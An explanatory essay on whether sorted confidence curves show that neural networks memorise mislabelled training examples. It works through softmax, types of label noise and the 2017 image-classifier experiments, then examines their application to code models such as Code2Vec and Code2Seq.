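# Prediction confidence as evidence that a neural network has memorised its training examples

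## Confidence, wrong labels and what it means to memorise an example

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph as "cat" or "dog", or a scanned digit as a number from 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of labelled examples. For each input, the network gives every class a probability. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

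A network can learn to predict its training labels by learning features that images of the same class share, such as those common to dogs, or by memorising, which means fitting particular images one at a time. A network that has memorised wrong labels does worse on new inputs, and memorised data can leak and expose the people it came from.

Some researchers have looked for memorisation by comparing the confidences of two networks, one trained on clean labels and the other on labels that are partly wrong. They sort each network's confidences by size and compare the two curves. One group did this with models of program code, using their confidences on the same clean held-out programs. Whether a gap between such curves is evidence of memorisation depends on how a network arrives at its confidence and how much information remains after sorting.

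### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and frog become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits keeps dog as the prediction but raises its probability to 0.87, so confidence can rise without any prediction changing. Confidence also cannot fall below 1/K, the smallest possible value for the largest of K probabilities, which is 0.1 with ten classes.

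Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a single example, this is minus the natural logarithm of the given-label probability, the probability the network assigns to the label written in the dataset. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Softmax never outputs exactly 1, so the loss never reaches zero, and raising the given-label probability always lowers it further. The formula doesn't include the true class, so if the dataset labels a dog as a frog, the loss falls as the network assigns more probability to "frog".

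Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write out the gradient, which determines the direction of each training step. Each example contributes to it through the difference p − y, where p is the list of probabilities and y is 1 at the given label and 0 elsewhere. For a dog labelled "frog", with the probabilities above, the differences are 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and −0.91 for frog. Training moves against the gradient, so this example pushes the dog and cat logits down and the frog logit up. Once the given label's probability is near 1, the differences are near 0 and the example has little effect on the gradient.

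One such adjustment is a training step, which normally uses a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. With batches of 256, each epoch took about 235 steps, so their 200 epochs took about 47,000. Other experimenters use the full training set at every step, so each step is also an epoch.

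### Three probabilities for one image

Confidence is easy to confuse with the given-label probability and the true-label probability, which come from the same softmax. On a correctly labelled example, those two are equal, and confidence equals them if the network predicts that label. On a mislabelled example, the given and true labels are different classes, so all three values can differ. The invented figures below are for a photograph of a dog that the dataset labels "frog".

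| Stage of training | Predicted label | Confidence | Given-label probability (frog) | True-label probability (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | dog | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Middle | dog | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Late | frog | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, observed this order of events in a real network. They randomly changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tracked how often the network predicted the original, correct label for those images as training progressed. The rate started at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, and climbed to around 70% near the point where one would stop training to get the best validation accuracy. By the end of training it had fallen to zero, because the network had fitted every training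 label, including the wrong ones.

The confidence column shows that the network's confidence was fairly high, then low, then very high. It doesn't show that the 0.70 was for the right answer and the 0.97 for the wrong one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found the same problem with entropy, which measures how evenly the predicted probabilities spread over the classes and, like confidence, ignores the label. They followed two images of a nevus, a harmless mole, through training. One was mislabelled as melanoma, and the other was correctly labelled but hard to classify. Their entropy curves were almost indistinguishable. Agreement with the given label did separate the two kinds of image. Predictions for mislabelled images kept contradicting the label, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images matched it at some points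 in training and contradicted it at others.

### Learning from a pattern and fitting one example

Ren and colleagues use two effects to explain why a network passes through the right answer on its way to the wrong one. A training step on one image also shifts the network's predictions for other images, and the shift is larger the more similarly the network represents the two images. Most of the other dogs in the training set are labelled "dog", so training on them pushes the prediction for the mislabelled dog towards "dog". Training on the mislabelled dog itself pushes its prediction towards "frog", but this happens only once per epoch.

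Early in training, these pulls are of comparable strength, so the many correctly labelled dogs outweigh the one mislabelled image. As the network learns to classify the other dogs correctly, their p − y shrinks and their pull weakens, which leaves the mislabelled image's own label as the main influence on the network's prediction for that image. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear classifier that separates two clouds of points. During early training, the correctly labelled examples lose weight in the gradient and the wrongly labelled ones gain it. In the limit, the classifier fits every wrong label.

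A network has learned an example from a pattern if training on other examples is enough for it to produce the label, and has fitted the example individually if it produces the label only because it was trained on that example. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these "pattern learning" and "memorization learning". They complain, with some justification, that many papers use "memorisation" as a synonym for learning or fitting. The strictest definition they list compares networks trained with and without the example.

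A network can predict "dog" for a correctly labelled photograph of a dog because it has learned what dogs look like or because it has memorised that photograph, and we can't tell which from the prediction. But if an experimenter replaces the label with a randomly chosen wrong one, such as "frog", the other training examples give the network no reason to predict "frog" for that photograph. A network that does so has almost certainly fitted that image individually. Li and colleagues suggest that a network might fit a mole wrongly labelled as melanoma by using an incidental feature of that one picture, such as its lighting or sensor noise.

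Networks often learn patterns first and memorise later, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), with some of the answers wrong and the whole training set used at every step. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones under every optimiser they tried, and a three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order early in training. So the fact that a network learned a prediction early does not by itself prove that the prediction came from a pattern.

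### Kinds of wrong label

The tie-breaking argument applies only to wrong labels that nobody could have predicted, and some label noise is predictable. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the usual types of label noise.

- **Symmetric noise** gives every wrong class the same chance. With K classes and a probability δ of error, each wrong class gets δ/(K − 1).
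- **Class-conditional noise** lets the chances depend on the true class. A table with one row per true class holds the probability of each label that might replace it. In the special case of pair noise, each class has a single partner, so that every mislabelled 3 becomes a 4.
- **Instance-dependent noise** lets the chances depend on the individual example as well, so that a blurred dog is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

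Symmetric noise shares the main simplification of class-conditional noise, which is that every dog photograph is equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever it looks like. Human annotators' mistakes depend partly on how the image looks. Islam and colleagues lowered the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur and snout disappeared, and the remaining silhouette looked like a black cat. A network might label that image "cat" from a general pattern, without memorising it. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) rates pair noise as harder to deal with than symmetric noise because its wrong labels are visually plausible, and treats instance-dependent noise as closer to real annotation mistakes.

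Pair noise can also make a network seem to memorise examples sooner than it does. Baygorrea and Gomes gave 40% of their MNIST images the label of the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, but it also predicted the next digit for many correctly labelled ones. They calculated that the figure would be 19.4% if predictions were unrelated to which particular images were mislabelled. Nearly all of the 21% therefore came from errors the network made across whole classes, rather than from memorising individual images.

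The noise rate is the fraction of training examples whose label has been replaced by a wrong one. Some experimenters draw the replacement from all K classes, including the true one, so 1/K of the replacements leave the label unchanged. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels this way produces a noise rate of 36%.

### The memorised fraction

With planted labels the experimenter knows which examples are wrong and what their true labels are, and can simply count:

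memorised fraction = (wrongly labelled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given) / (all wrongly labelled training examples)

Liu and colleagues plotted this quantity for CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) calls it the "memorization ratio". It is also useful to measure the share of the same examples for which the network predicts the *true* label. The two shares need not add up to 1, since the network may predict a third class.

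On MNIST with a symmetric noise rate of 40%, Baygorrea and Gomes found that after five epochs the network predicted the true label for 95.7% of the mislabelled digits and the wrong given label for no more than 3%. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20 and 98% by epoch 200. Accuracy on the test digits, scored against their clean labels, fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. At a noise rate of 80%, the share of mislabelled digits predicted as neither the true nor the given class reached 36% around epoch 16, so a network that has stopped predicting the true label for an example has not necessarily memorised the wrong one.

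A wrong label predicted with probability 0.4 adds as much to the memorised fraction as one predicted with probability 0.99. Because the fraction doesn't measure confidence, only experiments can show whether the two are linked.

### The sorted confidence curve

A sorted confidence curve plots a network's confidences on n examples, sorted by size, against their rank. If the order is ascending and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the curve is the empirical quantile function of the confidences. Its height at a position u is the smallest value x such that at least a share u of the confidences are at or below x. Many plots use descending order, which mirrors the curve and leaves all areas unchanged.

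The curve is a staircase. Each step is 1/n wide and as high as one confidence, so the area under the curve is the sum of the confidences divided by n, which is their mean.

The area between two such curves is called the 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each set of confidences is a pile of earth spread along a line, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) explains that, on a line, moving the smallest value to the smallest, the next to the next, and so on takes the least work. For two sets of equal size, you can therefore compute the distance by sorting both, subtracting rank by rank, and averaging the absolute differences. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the same formula. Here is the calculation for two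 networks with five examples each.

| Rank | Network A | Network B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.79** | **0.54** | **0.25** |

The distance, 0.25, equals the difference between the two means. This happens whenever one curve never dips below the other, and the distance then gives no information beyond the means. When the curves cross, the distance is larger than the difference between the means. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same mean as confidences of 0.6 and 0.6, but the distance between the two sets is 0.3.

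Sorting can hide disagreement between two networks. Suppose the five examples are the same five images for both networks, listed in network A's order, and network B's confidences on them are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The sorted curves are the same as those in the table, but the networks differ by 0.37 per image on average, and B is more confident than A on the fifth image by 0.3. In the sorted plot, A is at least as confident as B at every rank. The plot pairs A's least certain image with B's least certain image, which is a different picture. Matching by rank gives the smallest average difference of any pairing, so sorting can never make the networks appear to disagree more, on average, than they do image by image.

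Sorting the confidences also discards the labels. Suppose one network is trained on clean labels and another on labels of which 20% are wrong, and both fit their training labels completely, with a confidence of 0.99 on every training image. Their sorted curves on the training set are identical, even though the second network has memorised all of its wrong labels.

### Averaging over epochs

The model's confidence on an example changes during training, so reducing it to one number means either picking an epoch or averaging over several. Averaging discards the order of the values. An example that stays at 0.6 for five epochs has the same mean confidence as one that rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and (after rounding) 1.0.

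The predicted label may also change during training. The dog labelled "frog" had confidences of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.69, but the first two were for "dog" and the third was for "frog". The average probability over the same three moments was 0.37 for "dog" and 0.46 for "frog", so 0.69 is not the average probability of any label.

How much this matters in practice depends on which part of training is measured. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) reports that the probability of the given label has a lower mean and a higher variance for mislabelled examples than for correctly labelled ones, particularly in the second half of training. The mean alone does not capture this difference in variance. Baygorrea and Gomes tested both kinds of measure for finding mislabelled digits. They used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrongly labelled example above a random correctly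 labelled one (0.5 is guessing). At a noise rate of 20%, over the first 50 epochs, mean confidence scored 0.889 and the variance of the class probabilities from epoch to epoch scored 0.969. Over the first ten epochs, mean confidence did better, at 0.690 against 0.619, probably because the memorised fraction only reached a tenth at around epoch 11 and few predictions had changed yet.

Averaging can also help when it covers only recent predictions and includes the probabilities of all the labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the predictions for a single hard image changed so much from step to step that Ren and colleagues could see no pattern until they took a running average. The most probable label was the true one for over 80% of the 1,000 mislabelled images with this smoothing, compared with about 70% without it.

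## Image classifiers in 2017: sorting examples by how often they are misclassified

The comparison of sorted curves grew out of a dispute about how image classifiers fit their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained several standard networks on the relabelled images without changing the training settings. A small version of Inception, a widely used image network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

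The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. On the classical account, a learning procedure does well on new data because it can only produce simple classifiers, so it should fail to fit random labels. These networks fitted them almost perfectly, which means they have the capacity to memorise a whole dataset. But 100% training accuracy doesn't show whether they use that capacity when the labels are real.

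### A hundred networks, one epoch each

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tried to answer it by looking for differences between training on real data and training on noise. They gave no formal definition of memorisation and took it to be "the behavior exhibited by DNNs trained on noise" (DNNs are deep neural networks). They worked with three kinds of dataset:

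- real images with their real labels
- "randX", in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the images
- "randY", in which the images are real and the labels random

The researchers reasoned that all examples should be about equally hard for a network that memorises them one at a time, whereas typical examples should be easier than odd ones for a network that learns patterns.

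To measure this, they trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without Inception's image filters, for a single epoch. They did this 100 times for each kind of dataset, with new random starting weights and a new order of examples each time. For each of 1,000 examples, they computed the share of the 100 networks that misclassified it, then plotted the 1,000 rates in order of size.

The experiment only works if training stops after one epoch. Networks trained to the end fit nearly every label, real or random, so all the misclassification rates would be close to zero and the curves would be flat.

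### How much spread chance alone produces

A sorted curve slopes even when every example is equally hard, because some examples get lucky. Suppose each network has the same probability p of classifying any example correctly, independently of the other networks. The number of networks out of 100 that get an example right then follows a binomial distribution:

P(k correct) = C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

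Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks out of 100. The share of correct networks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 0.03 if p is 0.1. For this p, the number of networks that classify each example correctly would range by chance from about 2 to about 20 among 1,000 equally hard examples. Without a reference, anyone looking at that curve would think some examples were easier than others.

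Arpit and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 values from a binomial distribution, with p set to the average share correct on randX, and plotted those as well. Any spread beyond this reference has to come from differences between the examples. If example i has its own probability pᵢ of being classified correctly, the expected variance of the observed shares is p̄(1 − p̄)/100 plus 0.99 times the variance of the pᵢ, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ.

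The randX curve lay close to the binomial reference. The curve for real data was much more spread out, with many examples that the networks consistently got right or wrong. The randY curve varied much less than the real one, but it also differed from the binomial. Arpit and colleagues concluded that real data contain easy examples. They conjectured that simple patterns explain these examples and that networks reliably learn them within the first epoch. They took the randY curve's mismatch with the binomial as a sign that networks use some shared patterns even when the labels are random.

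### Testing the inference

Later work has supported the finding about real data. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of one network on ImageNet and measured, after each epoch, the share of copies that classified each image correctly. After a few epochs, most images were classified correctly by either almost none or almost all of the copies, and images moved from the first group to the second as training continued. If the networks' errors had been independent, the shares would have clustered around the networks' average accuracy. The order in which images were learned correlated at 0.99 between two sets of copies of the same network and at 0.87 between that network and an older, weaker one. Held-out images fell into the same two groups.

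Hacohen and colleagues then shuffled the labels of a small set of mammal photographs. Their networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but the two groups disappeared, and the shares clustered around the average accuracy at every epoch. Different networks memorised the images in different orders.

A narrow spread can occur without memorisation, although the evidence so far links narrow spreads to memorisation and wide ones to pattern learning. Hacohen and colleagues found this on artificial datasets they built. One consisted of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes that differed in orientation and colour, and another consisted of points from two overlapping clouds. The networks learned both tasks, with no random labels involved, yet they shared little or no common order. On the clouds, the shares looked like those of independent networks. A curve no wider than chance therefore means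 that no example is reliably easier than the others, which can happen with or without memorisation.

A spread wider than chance would produce is also ambiguous. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and measured agreement as the number of images that all five got right divided by the number that at least one got right. With random labels, agreement grew more slowly but still exceeded what independent networks would show, which they note contradicts Hacohen and colleagues. The two groups used different images and measures, so the conflict may not be direct, but the randY curve from 2017 is more consistent with Pliushch and colleagues' result.

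One possible explanation is that networks learn about the images even when the labels are useless. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel and colleagues found that training a network on random labels first can help it on a later task, though under some conditions it hurts. If so, "what networks do on noise" is a poor definition of memorisation, because it includes learning some patterns that the examples share.

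### Loss-sensitivity and critical samples

Arpit and colleagues backed up the sorted curves with two other measures. The first, loss-sensitivity, estimates how much each training example affects the rest of training. Changing a pixel in a training image changes the weights the network learns from it, and therefore its later losses. For an example x and the average loss Lₜ after t training steps, they computed

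gₓ = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

which is the sum, over the pixels of x, of the absolute size of each pixel's effect on the loss. They averaged this over the training steps.

They then used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to see how evenly the sensitivities were spread over the n examples:

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ gᵢ)

Four examples with a sensitivity of 1 each give G = 0, and sensitivities of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give G = 0.75. In a very small network trained on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, a few examples had high sensitivity when the data were real, and nearly all did when the data were random. Arpit and colleagues concluded that the network probably doesn't memorise real data, or at least not in the way it has to memorise random data.

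One of the paper's own checks weakens this. In it, every example had its own class, so the network had to learn to identify each one individually. Real digits and random inputs still produced different results, so the coefficient depends on the kind of input as well as on whether the network has to memorise.

The second measure concerns decision boundaries, where a network's prediction switches from one class to another. An image is a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most r can change the predicted label. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which a search finds such a change. Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. Their search moved each pixel in the direction given by the gradient and added random noise to avoid getting stuck where the gradient is zero.

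On held-out CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on random inputs or random labels had far more critical samples than a network trained on real data. The proportion of critical samples rose during training and then levelled off. On the training images, it rose and later fell, because training keeps pushing examples away from the decision boundary after the network has classified them correctly.

Critical samples are loosely related to confidence. On the boundary between two classes, their probabilities are equal, so neither can exceed 0.5. But a network whose logits change steeply can be very confident about an image right next to the boundary, so a high ratio of critical samples doesn't guarantee low confidence. Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) later adapted both measures to program code in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*. They took the Gini coefficient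 of the training losses themselves and renamed variables instead of changing pixels.

### Patterns before wrong labels

The most influential claim in the 2017 work is that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply.

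They also found that some training methods slow memorisation in particular. The most effective was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. It lowered training accuracy on random labels with little loss of accuracy on real held-out images. Adding examples to the dataset also lengthened training much more when many of the inputs were noise, as one would expect if the network must fit each noise example separately while a new real one mostly repeats known patterns.

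These measurements are all totals over many examples, and a rise and fall in held-out accuracy is indirect evidence of when a network fits wrong labels. Later researchers tracked the mislabelled examples themselves and mostly found the same order. On MNIST, Baygorrea and Gomes saw test accuracy peak between epochs 3 and 6, while memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12.

Liu and colleagues proved their result for a linear classifier, and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar one for a two-layer convolutional network. The network first fits every correctly labelled example and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes, then fits some of the wrong labels. The proof assumes two classes, inputs made of one informative part and one random part, and far more input dimensions than training examples.

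Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, narrowed the claim that networks learn easy examples first. They repeated the experiment on MNIST with 20,000 random labels. Test accuracy rose and fell as before, but accuracy on the randomly labelled examples improved slightly from the first epochs. They argue that a network learns easy and hard examples at the same time, but learns the easy ones faster, and their accuracy curves fit this description better than the original claim. They also found that the randomly labelled examples contributed more to each training step than the others, but this is weaker evidence because an example can change the weights a lot without the network fitting it.

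The order also depends on the labels and the training method. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that networks memorise human annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial label errors, since people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. Liu and Lu, who trained on the whole dataset at every step, saw the reverse order.

Held-out accuracy doesn't fall in every network that memorises wrong labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 photographs of each, plus 1,400 photographs of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network fitted the cars. In larger, deeper networks, it peaked after the network had fitted every car and hardly declined afterwards. The same happened when randomly labelled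 cats and dogs replaced the cars. Steady held-out accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has avoided memorising wrong labels.

### From a hundred networks to one network's confidence

Later researchers kept the sorted plot and the comparison with corrupted data, but replaced the misclassification rate with confidence. The two measures can rank examples in opposite orders, as these invented images show.

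| Image | Predictions of 100 networks | Misclassification rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all correct, each with probability 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| B | half correct and half wrong, each with probability 0.90 | 50% | 0.90 |
| C | all wrong, each with probability 0.95 | 100% | 0.95 |

Image A is the easiest and image C the hardest by misclassification rate, but C ranks highest by confidence. An image like C is plausible because Hacohen and colleagues found that networks tend to agree on an image's class even when they are wrong.

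The binomial reference can't be applied to confidences either. A misclassification rate is based on 100 separate trials, so a formula gives the spread that luck would produce. A confidence is a single output of a single network, and no such formula gives the spread to expect if all examples were equally hard. Training several networks on the same data would show how much their curves differ between runs, but not what the curve would be if all examples were equally hard.

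The 2017 experiment also did not measure whether a network had memorised a particular example. After one epoch each network had used each training example once, and the misclassification rates mainly reflect how well the other examples had prepared it. Arpit and colleagues inferred from the rates that real data contain patterns, and from the patterns that networks don't fit real data by memorising alone. Treating a fully trained network's confidence as evidence of memorisation is a different inference, made at a stage of training when the original curves would have been flat.

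The idea that some examples are harder than others for most networks does carry over. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and compared many scores of difficulty, including average loss and average accuracy over training. A single shared scale accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores. The rankings of individual examples were much less reliable. Between two averages of five runs each, an example's rank typically shifted by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, and some examples shifted far more. The hard examples varied most from run to run, and a search for memorised examples would be most likely to pick those out.

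## Code models: sorted probabilities on clean held-out programs

Rabin and colleagues applied the sorted plot to program code in a study that appeared in June 2021 and was last revised in September 2022. They trained one network on each version of the training set for a full training run and recorded its confidence, whereas Arpit and colleagues had trained a hundred networks for one epoch and counted their mistakes.

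They chose code because developers train code models largely on public repositories such as those on GitHub, where mistakes are common and many programs repeat one another. A network with millions of parameters can memorise such data, errors included, and still appear to understand programs.

### What counts as confidence in each task

The study covered code in Java, Python and Ruby. Its tasks included naming a method, locating a bug and matching code to a question.

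For the naming task, Rabin and colleagues trained two networks, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, to predict the name a programmer gave a Java method (a block of code that does one job) from the method's body. One of the datasets, Java-Top10, contains only methods with the ten most common names. Code2Vec picks a complete name from a list, so its confidence is the softmax probability of that name. Code2Seq generates the name in pieces called tokens, each with its own probability. For example, it would produce "getFileName" as "get", "file" and "name".

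In the bug-location task, the network looks for a variable misuse in a Python function. A variable misuse occurs when the programmer writes one variable but means another, as in "width * width" for the area of a rectangle. The networks for this task included transformers, which let each token use information from every other token, and graph networks, which pass information along links such as those between uses of the same variable.

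These networks point to a position in the program instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair* (Vasic, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design, in which a single network has one output for finding the bug and another for fixing it. This design did much better than the previous method, which tried repairs at every possible location and chose the best.

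*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes how such a network computes its probabilities. The network scores each token that could be the bug, along with an extra option for "no bug", and gives every other token a score of minus infinity. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the tokens with minus infinity get exactly zero. The confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

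In the search task, the network takes an English question and a piece of code and predicts whether the code answers the question. For this task, Rabin and colleagues used CodeBERT, a transformer already trained on a large collection of code and English text.

The lowest possible confidence also differs between tasks. It is 0.5 in the search task, which has only two labels, but in the bug-location task it depends on how many tokens in the program could be the bug. A search curve that never falls below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the search network is more confident than the others. Only curves for the same task and the same type of network are comparable.

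### What an average over tokens hides

A sorted curve needs one number per program, but a network that generates a name token by token produces a probability for each token. Rabin and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the tokens of each name. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) describes the same problem for generated descriptions of code and calls the mean of the token probabilities the simplest solution.

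The average can be the same for a name with one very doubtful token and a name with none. The probabilities below are invented.

| Measure | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.40, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.78 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Suppose name A is "setFileName". For the first token, the network split its probability between "set" and "get", the choice that determines what the method does. After "set", it gave "File" and "Name" high probabilities. It computes each later probability on the assumption that the earlier tokens are right, so these two high probabilities offset the low one for "set".

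*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) measures both the average and the product of the token probabilities. The product is the probability the network assigns to the whole sequence, so it is the closest match to Code2Vec's confidence in a complete name. But it shrinks with every added token, so long names look more doubtful than short ones. *Functional Entropy* (2026) corrects for length with the geometric mean. It also tries the lowest token probability as a score, because a single doubtful token can make the whole output unreliable.

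Averaging also affects the shape of a sorted curve. A program ends up at the low end only if the network gave low probability to most of the tokens in the name, so names with a single low-probability token move up towards the middle. This may explain part of the difference between a Code2Vec curve and a Code2Seq curve.

### From wrong labels to a sorted curve

For each task, Rabin and colleagues made versions of the training set with noise rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and kept the original as the version with 0%. They then followed the same procedure for each version:

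1. Train a network on that version.
2. After each epoch, or after a set number of training steps, run the network on every held-out program and record the probability of the label it predicts.
3. Average these probabilities for each program over the whole of training.
4. Sort the averages and plot them as one curve.

With T measurements, the value for held-out program xᵢ is

c̄ᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ maxₖ pₜ(k | xᵢ)

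where pₜ(k | xᵢ) is the probability of label k at measurement t.

All five networks are tested on the same original held-out programs. The "75% noise" curve therefore shows how confident a network trained on mostly wrong labels is when it sees clean programs for the first time. Confident wrong predictions raise the curve as much as confident correct ones.

The average over training depends on both how confident a network becomes and how soon it gets there. Suppose two networks train for ten epochs, and each has a confidence of 0.5 on a program before rising to 0.95. If the first rises after two epochs and the second after six, their averages are 0.86 and 0.68, although they finish at the same confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that image networks take somewhat longer to fit random labels than true ones. If code networks are similar, slower learning could explain some of the gap between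 a clean curve and a noisy one.

### The curves flatten

The networks trained on the original labels were highly confident about most held-out programs. When their confidence values are sorted in descending order, the curves stay near the top for most of their length and drop at the end, where a few programs have low values. Even a noise rate of 25% was usually enough to reduce the number of programs with confidence close to 1 and make the values decline more gradually.

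Rabin and colleagues call the shapes convex and concave, but which word applies depends on which axis shows confidence. With the values sorted in ascending order, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off is concave when confidence is on the vertical axis, but becomes convex if the axes are swapped.

They interpret the flattening as a sign of memorisation. On this view, the patterns a network learns from clean labels also make it confident about new programs, but what it memorises to fit wrong labels doesn't help it with those programs.

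The flattening shows that wrong labels changed how the networks respond to new programs, but it is weaker evidence that memorising caused the change. A network could also become less confident by learning to account for unreliable labels, without memorising any of them.

A network can also learn a lot from badly labelled code. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 75,000 Java programs, labelled by which of 250 programming problems each one solves. They trained on 45,000 of these programs and tested on clean ones. When half of the training labels were randomly chosen wrong ones, CodeBERT still classified 96.05% of the test programs correctly, compared with 98.05% without noise.

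This is possible because random errors are spread across many classes. With 250 classes and half of the labels wrong, the true class still accounts for half of the labels on programs that solve a given problem, while each wrong class accounts for about 0.2%. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy, not confidence, so we can't tell from their result whether CodeBERT's sorted curve would have flattened. But their result does make it risky to infer from a flat curve that a network has memorised examples instead of learning patterns.

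### Code2Vec and the number of parameters

Code2Vec was the main exception, as its curves barely changed when the noise rate went up, while Code2Seq's flattened. On Java-Top10, Code2Vec has 62.5 million parameters, about 16 times as many as Code2Seq's 3.8 million. Rabin and colleagues attributed the difference to capacity, arguing that a network with that many parameters can memorise anything, including noisy labels, and remain confident.

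If so, memorisation produces a flat curve in one network and an unchanged curve in another. Both outcomes then count as evidence for it, and we can't tell from the curve alone which networks have memorised. To test the explanation, we would have to measure each network's memorised fraction, which the held-out curves don't contain.

The two networks also differ in more than size. Both describe a program by paths through its syntax tree, a diagram of how the program's parts nest inside each other. Code2Vec stores a separate list of numbers for every path in its training data, and these lists take up many of its parameters. Code2Seq builds its description of each path from the path's smaller parts, so it needs far fewer parameters. Code2Vec's confidence is the probability of a whole name, while Code2Seq's is an average over tokens. A fairer test of capacity would compare a small Code2Vec with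 a large one.

Wang and colleagues' results also count against a simple link between size and memorisation. The table gives the accuracy of four of their networks on clean test programs. Wang and colleagues call pair noise "flip noise".

| Network | Parameters | No noise | 50% random noise | 40% flip noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7 million | 93.04% | 56.57% | 56.32% |
| GIN | 7 million | 93.23% | 78.73% | 61.42% |
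| CodeBERT | 125 million | 98.05% | 96.05% | 85.58% |
| UnixCoder | 125 million | 98.39% | 96.67% | 90.21% |

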